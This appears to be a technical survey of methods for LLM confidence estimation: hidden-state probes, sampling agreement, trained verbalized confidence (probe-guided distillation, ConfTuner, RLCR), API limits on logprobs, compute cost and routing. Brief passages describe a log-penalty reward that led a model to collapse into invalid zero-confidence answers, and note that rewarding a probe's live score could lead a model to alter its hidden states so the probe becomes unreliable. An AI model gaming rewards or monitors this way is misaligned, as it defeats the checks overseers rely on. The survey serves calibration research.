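Wang's separate FinQA results allow a rough estimate of whether averaging the probe and agreement would help. Their rank correlations are 0.28 to 0.48, so an equally weighted average helps only if the weaker signal's $d$ is at least 0.60 to 0.72 times the stronger one's. The ratio is about 0.79 for Llama and 0.78 for Gemma, so averaging should improve on the better signal. For Qwen, whose agreement signal is weak, the ratio is only 0.49, and the average would probably do worse than the probe alone. The estimate is rough because agreement takes nine possible values and doesn't follow a normal distribution.

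### Learning the weights

Averaging scores with equal weights works only if a high value of every score indicates the same outcome. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer ten smaller questions about each pair of sentences, then combined the answers to decide how the sentences relate. High scores on some questions indicated one class and high scores on others indicated the opposite class, so they cancelled out when averaged, and the AUPRC was 0.462, near chance. A logistic regression, which gave some of the scores negative weights, reached 0.912.

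In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), where UQ stands for uncertainty quantification, trained combinations of scores beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings on AUROC and in 29 on ECE. They also consistently beat CoCoA, a fixed formula that multiplies a response's token uncertainty by how much its meaning differs from that of other samples.

Fitting the weights requires a graded set of the model's own responses, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) notes for its tunable combination. With few graded responses, the weights can fit noise. The largest loss in the conformal study, 0.154, came from a small set of humanities questions. Simple methods are safer when graded responses are scarce. In the study of 32 settings, logistic regression and weighted averages were best at checking individual claims in long answers, while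 gradient boosting, a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees, tended to overfit.

There is little direct evidence on how well fitted combinations work on new datasets, which are a harder test, but related results give reason for caution. Wang's probe lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC when moved between the two sets of financial questions, though both contain questions about company filings. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), the AUROC of a classifier trained on the text of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 0.662 to 0.546 on TriviaQA. The model's token probabilities, which need no training, scored 0.782 there. A combination that gives most of its weight to such a classifier would probably also do poorly on a new dataset.

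A confidence score that still ranks answers well on new data may need a different cut-off. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) trained a confidence score on hidden states and applied it unchanged to six new question-answering datasets. It still ranked answers better than the competing methods, but at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 95% to 88%. Part of that drop came from the model itself, which answered only 65% of the new questions correctly, compared with 81% of the original ones. When the researchers chose a new cut-off on the new datasets so that 95% of accepted answers were right, the score accepted 20.7% of the answers, compared with at most 0.4% for the other methods.

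## Training models to state what a probe reads

Most applications receive only a model's text and can't run a probe. Some researchers therefore use the probe only during training, to teach the model to write the probe's estimate as its own stated confidence. Others skip the probe and train the model's stated confidence directly on whether its answers are right.

### Rewriting the number in a model's own traces

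Xi and colleagues call their method probe-guided self-distillation. It is a form of distillation in which the training traces come from a version of the same model. They applied it to Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B in five steps:

1. They sampled 20 traces for each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions, at a high temperature of 1.5 to get varied attempts. Each trace ends with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
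2. A linear probe scored each trace from the hidden state at the last token before the answer.
3. They replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score as a whole number. They also replaced any confidence number inside the reasoning, and left the rest of the text alone.
4. They kept at most one trace per question. They checked the traces in order, starting with the one whose score was closest to the question's average, and rejected any with several or conflicting confidence numbers. A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the wording fitted the new number. The first trace rated 5 went into the training set.
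5. They finetuned the base checkpoint (the model before post-training) on 10,000 of these traces.

For example, Qwen answered "York" when asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990, and gave a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was about 0.66, so the method changed both mentions of 85 in the trace to 66. The trace also contains "I'm not 100% sure", which fits the new number. The wrong answer stayed in the data because the method corrects only the confidence.

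The filter in step 4 can distort the training data. When Ministral is unsure, it tends to write long traces with several different confidence numbers, and only about 19% of its traces with a probe score below 0.2 passed. The researchers partly corrected for this by choosing the final 10,000 traces to restore the original mix of easy and hard questions and of right and wrong answers. Compared with choosing at random, this lowered Ministral's average ECE over four test sets from 0.123 to 0.105, but it made almost no difference for Qwen.

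Finetuning normally gives every token the same weight, and a trace has hundreds of reasoning tokens but only a few for the final score. For Qwen, Xi and colleagues therefore gave the score tokens three times the weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q), \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if } y_t \text{ is part of the final score} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $q$ is the question. Ministral writes its score twice, in its reasoning and again afterwards, so it needed no extra weight.

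They also tested a question-level variant, which labels the kept trace with the average probe score over all 20 traces for that question. The probe ranks traces for the same question only weakly, and averaging removes the differences between their scores.

### Results on Qwen3-14B

Two controls use the same procedure but write a different number into the traces. One uses the model's empirical accuracy, the share of its samples for that question that were right. The other uses the share of those samples that gave the same answer as the trace. In the table, "other sets" is the average over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA, which the training data did not include.

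| Stated confidence of Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Finetuned with the original numbers | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Finetuned on empirical accuracy | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Finetuned on answer frequency | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
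| Finetuned on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Finetuned on average probe scores | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| The probe itself, on the original answers | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

Rescaling takes less compute and works just as well on TriviaQA, but its ECE on the other sets is more than twice that of the model trained on probe scores. Finetuning with the original numbers changed little, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the new labels.

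Ministral's ECE on the other sets fell from 0.634 to 0.140, and to 0.089 with the question-level variant. The variant probably helps Ministral more than Qwen because Ministral's scores for single traces differ from the question's average by 7.7 points, compared with 2.5 for Qwen.

The trained Qwen model's stated confidence levels are also less inconsistent with one another. Xi and colleagues added up each model's stated confidence in different answers to the same question. Only one of the answers can be right, so the total should be at most 1. It averaged 2.29 for the original model and 1.38 for the trained one.

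On SimpleQA, the question-level variant has a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the 0.071 from always stating the model's average accuracy there. The trained model also has the probe's difficulty in detecting mistakes that the model repeats. When Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure on MMLU, the trained model stated an average confidence of 0.69 where it chose the same wrong option in all four option orders.

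### Why a more accurate label trained a worse model

On the other sets, the model trained on empirical accuracy had twice the ECE of the model trained on probe scores, although empirical accuracy measures what stated confidence is supposed to predict. Empirical accuracy was also closer to the model's true accuracy on Qwen's training questions, where an estimate from ten graded samples had a root-mean-square error of 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the average of ten probe scores.

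To find out why, Xi and colleagues mixed the two kinds of labels, which differ in how they rank the traces and in how their values are spread out. One mixed set took its ranking from empirical accuracy and its values from the probe, and the other took its ranking from the probe and its values from empirical accuracy.

| Ranking from | Values from | TriviaQA, ECE | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
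| Empirical accuracy | Empirical accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 |
| Empirical accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 |
| Probe | Empirical accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 |

Most of the gain on the other sets comes from the probe's ranking, and that gain is concentrated in questions the model almost never answers correctly. On these questions, the model trained on empirical accuracy stated an average confidence of 0.29, while the model trained on the probe's ranking with the same spread of values stated 0.18.

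Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's labels are easier to learn than labels based on empirical accuracy. The probe computes its score from the model's hidden state, so a model reading the same text can learn to reproduce it. Empirical accuracy also depends on things the hidden state doesn't encode, which the model can only memorize one question at a time. Consistent with this, the trained models' stated confidence correlated at 0.92 with their training labels when the labels came from the probe, and at 0.86 when they came from empirical accuracy.

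This is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect and covers only Qwen. The filter may also have contributed by removing more low-confidence examples from the data with empirical-accuracy labels, since a label near zero is likely to clash with a confidently worded trace.

### What the training did to the answers

Qwen's accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% to 74.9% on TriviaQA and from 25.8% to 27.9% on the other sets, and Ministral's gains were similar. Qwen's accuracy rose just as much when the researchers kept the original confidence numbers, but didn't rise when they started from the post-trained checkpoint. So the gain comes from finetuning the base checkpoint, not from the probe.

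The researchers traced most of the finetuned model's accuracy gain to recall. On TriviaQA, the right answer appeared somewhere in 78.9% of the finetuned model's reasoning traces, compared with 76.4% of the original's. When it did appear, both models gave it as their final answer about equally often.

The finetuning may have made the model worse at maths. The finetuned model got 90.4% of its MATH solutions right, compared with 94.4% for the original, though the original's figure seems to cover only the 70% of its traces that had a readable confidence score. A base model finetuned only on trivia could plausibly lose some of the maths skill that post-training had added, so it makes sense to test a general-purpose model's other abilities after using this method.

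### A filter that removed every reason for doubt

Cacioli tried a related approach on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on almost every answer. Gemma answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The paper calls this signal self-consistency, but computing it requires an answer key because it counts correct answers rather than matching ones.

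The pre-registered plan was to keep only questions for which Gemma's most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn to write wrong answers. After training with LoRA, the AUROC of stated confidence had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The plan's rules required stopping at that point.

The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Gemma got 963 of the 2,000 questions right all ten times and 729 wrong all ten times, so at least 87% of the 1,107 questions that passed the filter had a target of 95%. A model can do very well on such data by writing 95% every time.

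Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with the targets shuffled between questions stayed at 0.501. But the model had learned to use only two numbers, because 85% of the training targets were at one extreme or the other. It stated 5% on 494 test answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% on 498, of which 77% were right. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18, so the confidence is badly calibrated, though it separates right answers from wrong ones reasonably well.

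Without the filter, accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost exactly as far as it had with the filter. So the wrong answers in the training data probably didn't cause the drop. Xi and colleagues also trained on wrong answers and saw no drop in accuracy.

Cacioli says the training compresses the signal from ten samples, which has an AUROC of 0.999, into a single answer and loses about a quarter of that signal. But the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the samples are right, which no deployed system could do. A fairer comparison is with the best linear probe on the same model, which scored 0.837.

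*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) introduces CalibSFT, which trains a model's stated confidence on every response but trains its reasoning and answers only on correct responses. This gives the model many low-confidence targets without training it to reproduce the wrong answers.

### Finetuning toward the probe with LoRA

Cacioli's next study, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), replaced the sample counts with the continuous scores of a linear probe. It covered eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Training changed only the attention keys, the attention outputs and the feed-forward layers, leaving the queries, the values and the final output layer fixed.

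For models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B over six training runs each. The Llama result is higher than the 0.774 from the rescue on Gemma, but the two come from different models. Stated confidence also separated right from wrong answers on two question sets outside the training data, with an AUROC of 0.757 on NQ and 0.834 on PopQA.

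The training worked less well at 70 billion parameters. A two-stage version closed 66% of the gap, but only when Cacioli computed the confidence from the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens instead of taking the number the model wrote. That requires access to token probabilities, which are unavailable for many closed models.

Cacioli also tested where the training takes effect by copying hidden states, presumably between the trained and untrained models. Copying them at the token where the model states its confidence transferred about 90% of the training's effect in either direction. It left 83% of the answers unchanged, so it mostly affected the confidence rather than the answer. Copying a state from the middle of the question had no effect. Cacioli concludes that the information was already in the model and that the training repaired how it reaches the stated number.

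### Training directly on right and wrong

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train the stated number without a probe or a target confidence. The model answers a question, and the training software reads the probability $q_i$ that it gives to each possible confidence $i$ from 0 to $N$, where $N$ is usually 100. The loss is the Brier score averaged over those probabilities, with $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

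$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the average loss from stating $i$ is

$$p\left(1 - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{i}{N} - p\right)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on $i$, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to $p$. An answer with a two-thirds chance of being right should get 67%.

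Three models were trained on HotpotQA and tested on it and four other datasets. The average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for an 8B Ministral model. For Qwen2.5 7B it fell only from 0.378 to 0.287.

Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with ConfTuner, starting from the post-trained checkpoint. The fairest comparison is with the version of the probe method that also started there. The scores are averages over the three datasets outside the training data.

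| Training method | Starting checkpoint | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner | Post-trained | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe scores | Post-trained | 0.135 | 0.774 | 0.154 |
| Probe scores | Base | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Average probe scores | Base | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

Starting from the same checkpoint, ConfTuner did better on all three measures, and it still had the best AUROC and Brier score when compared with the versions that started from the base model. Much of its lead comes from SimpleQA, where its AUROC was 0.769, compared with 0.673 for the question-level variant. The variant was ahead on NQ-open. Xi and colleagues ran ConfTuner only once, so small differences mean little, but the comparison is not strong evidence that a model needs a probe's scores to learn good confidence.

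ConfTuner has a different drawback for reasoning models because it trains only the final confidence number. About 22% of its responses stated a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. In one typical case, the model stated a confidence of around 60% in its reasoning and then gave 20 as the final number. The share with a gap that large was 0.1% for the model trained on probe scores, because the researchers had rewritten both numbers together.

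Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence at once. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Ordinary training pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess costs nothing. RLCR subtracts a Brier penalty, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

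where $c$ is the stated confidence. A right answer stated at 1 earns 1, a wrong answer stated at 0 earns 0, and a wrong answer stated at 1 earns -1. By the same algebra as before, the average reward is $p^2 - (c - p)^2$. The best confidence is again $p$, and the reward for an honest answer is $p^2$, so it still pays to be right.

With a logarithmic penalty, a model also maximizes its expected reward on any given answer by stating its true confidence, but a bad answer can earn more than a good one. With natural logarithms and equal weights on correctness and the penalty, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, stated at confidence $p$, earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is -0.31 at $p = 0.3$. An answer that is sure to be wrong, stated at zero confidence, earns 0. An honest attempt earns more than that only when $p$ is above about 0.65.

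Damani and colleagues found this collapse on a toy task. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so its ECE and accuracy were both 0. The model trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02.

They also argue that rewarding only right answers often makes calibration worse on other kinds of question. The evidence is mixed, since reinforcement learning after distillation improved calibration in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

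Xi and colleagues couldn't get a reward of this kind to work on Qwen3-14B. Over 437 training steps, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They say they tuned these runs only lightly. One likely cause is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model produces, and a model that nearly always states about 0.9 rarely produces a low one. CalibSFT is meant to give such training a better starting point. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which also uses reinforcement learning, reports much better calibration that carried over to new tasks.

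### Whether the probe still works afterwards

I found no published test that runs the original probe on a model trained to state that probe's scores. Xi and colleagues applied their frozen probe only to the original model's answers, so the probe's good results in their comparison don't show how well it would work on the trained model.

A probe may lose some accuracy after finetuning, because finetuning changes the weights and the same text then produces different hidden states. A direction that separated right answers from wrong ones may no longer do so. The change may be especially large for Xi and colleagues, because they trained their probe on the post-trained model but started finetuning from the base model.

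Probes can lose calibration after much smaller changes. Xi and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 and compared a probe fitted at 0.6 with one refitted at 1.5. The two did equally well on Qwen, but on Ministral the original probe's average ECE was 0.100, compared with 0.054 for the refitted one.

The training doesn't reward the model for changing its hidden states to raise the probe's score, though, because both Xi and colleagues and Cacioli computed the scores before training and used them as fixed labels. A method that rewarded a model for the probe's current score would encourage such changes, and the probe could then become unreliable even if its score kept improving. ConfTuner and RLCR avoid this risk because they use only correctness.

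*HARISSA* (2026), a system that decides when a small local model should pass a question on, finetunes the model with LoRA on whether its answers were right. It then trains a new probe on the finetuned model's own answers and recalibrates the scores on separate data. This is the safer procedure for anyone who wants both a trained confidence number and a working probe, but it requires newly graded answers each time the model changes.

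## Access, compute and delay

Apple lets app developers use a language model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on the customer's device. Developers get the model's text but not its hidden states or token probabilities, so they can't use a probe. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested which signals still work under those conditions.

On 2,900 factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly below chance. The expected calibration error was 0.70, which implies that the model answered about 29% of the questions correctly. The grader accepted only answers that matched the reference after minor clean-up, so the true accuracy may be higher. The researchers then compared five signals on trivia questions and grade-school maths problems.

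| Signal | Generations | Trivia, AUROC | Maths, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Ratio of hedging to checking phrases in the reasoning | 1 | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| The two above combined | 1 | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of the response | 1 | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement across five samples | 5 | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Agreement across samples beat the best other signal by 0.194 on trivia and 0.108 on maths. The comparison left out P(True), which a developer could estimate from repeated replies.

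Pandey and colleagues also built a filter that draws five samples and withholds the answer when they disagree. On 103 factual questions, it raised accuracy on the answers given from 42.7% to 82.8%, but it answered only 28.2% of the questions. The model alone gave about 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones, while the filtered version gave 24 right and 5 wrong. The filter therefore removed 54 wrong answers, but it also lost 20 right ones and required five times as much generation.

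On 76 questions with a false premise, such as one about something that doesn't exist, the filter cut confident fabrications from 75% to 3%. Part of that drop is probably due to general caution, since the filter also withheld 72% of answers to ordinary questions. In Chauhan's tests on unanswerable questions, sampling scores were barely better than chance at separating fabrications from acceptable responses.

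### What each signal needs

| Signal | What the user must be able to read | Needed for training | Extra generation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on correctness | Hidden states | Graded answers, from hundreds to tens of thousands | None |
| Probe trained on disagreement | Hidden states | About ten samples per training question | None |
| First-token confidence | Probabilities of the most likely tokens | Nothing | None |
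| P(True) | Token probabilities, or several replies | Nothing | One short query, or several |
| Verbalized confidence | Text | Nothing | A few tokens |
| Sampling consistency | Text | Nothing | One or more full answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus a model that judges entailment | Nothing | Usually five to ten full answers |

Every signal needs some graded answers to calibrate its scores as probabilities or to set a cut-off. Anyone with a model's weights can use all seven signals. A company could keep its model's hidden states private by running a probe on its own servers and returning only the score.

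### What commercial interfaces return

OpenAI's interface returns token log probabilities (logprobs) for some models. The forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a working request for GPT-4.1 nano's 20 most likely tokens at each position.

OpenAI's reasoning models are more restricted. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, also on OpenAI's forum, quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return token probabilities when the user sets reasoning effort to "none", but not if the user also requires the reply to follow a fixed data format.

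OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 lists "none" among the reasoning settings, so token probabilities may be available for that model too. The reseller EvoLink says GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept "none". If so, users probably can't get token probabilities from them at all. Forum posts and a reseller's manual are weak sources, and the rules have changed between model versions. A developer should therefore send a test request before designing around token probabilities.

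Anthropic's documentation for its Ruby library lists no request setting that returns token probabilities. Anthropic models released after Claude Opus 4.6 also no longer let users set top-p or top-k, which limit the choice to the more probable tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts both, along with temperature, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

In an older post, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported getting an error when requesting token probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. A reply confirmed that the interface didn't support them. That may have changed since, and Google's other interfaces may differ.

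Users can measure stated confidence and agreement across samples on all of these models. But agreement depends on the sampling settings, as Sarfati and colleagues found when they raised the temperature. If a provider changes its default settings, or a new model doesn't accept the old ones, a cut-off for agreement may need to change too.

### Tokens and seconds

The compute and delay each signal adds depend mostly on how many tokens the model generates. At 50 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes 6 seconds and a 10,000-token reasoning trace takes 200 seconds.

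The table assumes that a stated confidence takes 10 tokens and that the original answer counts as one of the samples. The delays for parallel sampling assume that response lengths follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. The system has to wait for the longest response, which is on average 17% longer than the average response with two samples and 46% longer with ten. In the last two columns, the figure for the short answer comes first.

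| Signal | Extra tokens, 300-token answer | Extra tokens, 10,000-token trace | Extra delay, in parallel | Extra delay, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| One confidence question | 10 | 10 | Not possible | 0.2 s / 0.2 s |
| Two samples | 300 | 10,000 | 1 s / 34 s | 6 s / 200 s |
| Ten samples | 2,700 | 90,000 | 3 s / 92 s | 54 s / 30 min |

Many methods draw ten extra samples, which adds 3,000 tokens for a 300-token answer and 100,000 for a 10,000-token trace. Ten samples are practical for most short answers, but hard to justify for long traces unless a mistake would have serious consequences. Fewer samples may be enough, because adding stated confidence to agreement between two samples can predict mistakes as well as eight samples of either signal alone.

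The confidence question takes slightly more compute than the table shows if it is sent in a separate request, because the model must process the question and answer again. Including the trace adds another 10,000 input tokens. Asking for the confidence in the same reply avoids the extra input.

Semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers, with an entailment model checking each pair in both directions. Eleven answers require checking 10 pairs if they all mean the same thing, because each new answer needs only one comparison, and 55 pairs if they all differ. Counting matching numbers or multiple-choice letters needs no model.

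On a phone, a single chip generates all the samples, even when they run in parallel. Pandey and colleagues expect batching to keep the delay below five times that of a single answer, but the extra computation still drains the battery.

A probe avoids the extra compute and delay of sampling at run time, but it has to be trained first. Training on 10,000 graded answers, about as many as Xi and colleagues used, takes 10,000 generations. Drawing nine extra samples per question takes that many after about 1,100 questions, whatever the length of the answers. So in a busy system, a probe soon uses less compute overall than sampling, even if the developer has to retrain it for each new model. This calculation leaves out grading, which can be more expensive than generating the answers when people have to check them.

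### Cheaper substitutes for sampling

Kossen and colleagues designed their 2024 semantic entropy probes to avoid the cost of sampling, which they put at five to ten times that of a single answer. They trained a probe in four steps:

1. The model answers each training question once, and the researchers store one hidden state.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, and they compute the semantic entropy of those samples.
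3. They pick the cut-off that best splits the entropies into a low group and a high group.
4. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the group from the stored hidden state.

The answers don't need grading, so the training questions can be any text that suits the model. But generating ten samples per question takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 questions, the probe needs 110,000 generations for training and saves computation only after about 11,000 live questions.

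These probes also work at the last token of the question, with slightly lower scores. To test whether a probe tracks uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

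On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, probes predicted semantic entropy very well even from early layers of Llama 2 7B. This is because many BioASQ questions call for a yes or no answer. Such answers leave little room for different meanings, so a probe can score well just by recognizing that kind of question.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip the probe and read the probabilities at the first token of the answer itself, after any prefix such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

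$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \ln p_i$$

A φ score of 1 means that one token has all the probability, and 0 means that all 100 tokens are equally likely. The score is not the probability that the answer is right. If the probability is split evenly between two first tokens, φ is still 0.85, and if it is split evenly among five, φ is 0.65. A system would have to rescale φ or choose a cut-off using graded answers.

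The figures are average AUROCs over three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA.

| Signal | Generations | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning, ten samples | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

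First-token confidence needs about 1/11 as much generation as agreement does. Its lead over agreement exceeded the noise in only three of the six model-dataset pairs, so the two seem to perform about equally well on these questions. Adding agreement to first-token confidence raised AUROC by 0.021 on average.

One weakness of the method is that two answers with the same meaning can start with different tokens. In the earlier example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first tokens differ even though 90% of the probability is on one city. This problem should get worse as answers get longer, and Gabriel and Wang don't claim that their results carry over to long responses or larger models.

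First-token confidence may also help least when sampling takes the most compute, as it does with long reasoning traces. Cheng and colleagues found that even short reasoning makes token probabilities less useful for detecting mistakes, and a 10,000-token trace probably has the same effect. On a closed model, the method depends on access to token probabilities, and a score computed from 20 of them may differ from one computed from 100.

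Bhatnagar and colleagues claim that their probe adds less than 0.1% to the computation for a single token. This holds for their smallest detector, which has 3 million weights, about 0.04% of the 7.6 billion in Qwen2.5-7B. Their largest has 37 million, or about 0.5%. The transformer version used in their main experiments has 4 million weights and reads every token of the question. For a 20-token question, it needs about 1% of the computation for one generated token, which is negligible compared with generating a 300-token answer.

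### Checking a long answer as the model writes

Samples are hard to compare when an answer contains many claims, because two long answers rarely cover the same points. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes that score every token as the model produces it. They limited the task to detecting made-up entities, such as names, dates and citations, because entities have clear boundaries in the text.

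Models wrote long, detailed answers to thousands of prompts about topics, people, citations and court cases. To label the answers, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported or not. The probe's score for an entity is the highest score among its tokens. Training gradually shifted the weight from scoring every token to scoring each entity by this maximum, because in an entity such as "born in 2002", only the last token may be wrong.

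For Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Adding LoRA weights raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90 but also changed the model's own output slightly, so the researchers added a penalty to limit this. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but those trained on short answers did much worse on long ones.

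The labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities. At those rates, if a fifth of all entities were false, about 44% of the flagged ones would be correct. Noise like this usually lowers every method's score. But unlike semantic entropy, a probe trained on the labels can also learn the labeller's systematic errors, which may explain some of the probe's 0.16 lead.

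Obeso and colleagues also report that a probe trained on one model can detect false entities in another model's text. A user without access to a closed model's hidden states could therefore feed its answer to an open model and run the probe there. The open model would have to process the answer, but no extra samples would be needed. The probe could judge only whether the text appears false based on the open model's hidden states, and it would have no access to the closed model's own uncertainty.

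### Answering at once or spending more

A system can use a low-compute signal to decide which answers to return immediately and which to check with more samples, a search or a stronger model.

The simplest version needs only the model's text output. The system draws two samples, returns the answer if they match, and draws eight more if they don't. If the first two disagree on a quarter of questions, the average is four samples per question instead of ten. For 10,000-token traces, that is 40,000 tokens per question instead of 100,000. With parallel sampling, though, the questions that need more samples take two rounds, or about 400 seconds instead of 200.

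A system that returns unanimous answers immediately also returns every mistake that all the samples repeat, and such mistakes were common in Wang's financial test. If the model's weights are available, running a probe on the unanimous answers requires no extra generation and can flag some of them for checking.

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose a router that acts even earlier. Their detector processes the question while the model starts to answer. If the risk of a mistake looks low, the user gets the answer with no added delay. Otherwise the system stops and passes the question to a stronger model. A router will receive unfamiliar questions, and when they trained their question-only detector on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUROC mostly stayed between 0.72 and 0.88.

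The paper doesn't test the router with a stronger model behind it. Its evidence is a curve showing that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA rises from 85.7% when the detector rejects no questions to 95.6% when it rejects 40%. But another table in the paper gives the model's TriviaQA accuracy as 56.7%. The curve and the table can't describe the same questions, because 95.6% accuracy on the remaining 60% would mean correct answers to 57.4% of all questions, more than the model got right in total. The gain from rejecting questions is probably real, but its size is unclear.

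Whether routing saves money depends on the share of questions passed to the stronger model. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per question and a stronger one costs 20. If a free detector passes on 20% of questions after the small model has answered, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5, a quarter of the cost of always using the stronger model. Stopping the small model before it answers those questions lowers the average only to 4.8. The five-sample filter from the audit of Apple's model withheld 72% of answers. Passing on those questions would bring the average to 5 + 0.72 × 20 = 19.4, almost no saving. A developer who pays nothing for generation on the customer's device would save 28%, but the five samples would use the customer's battery power.
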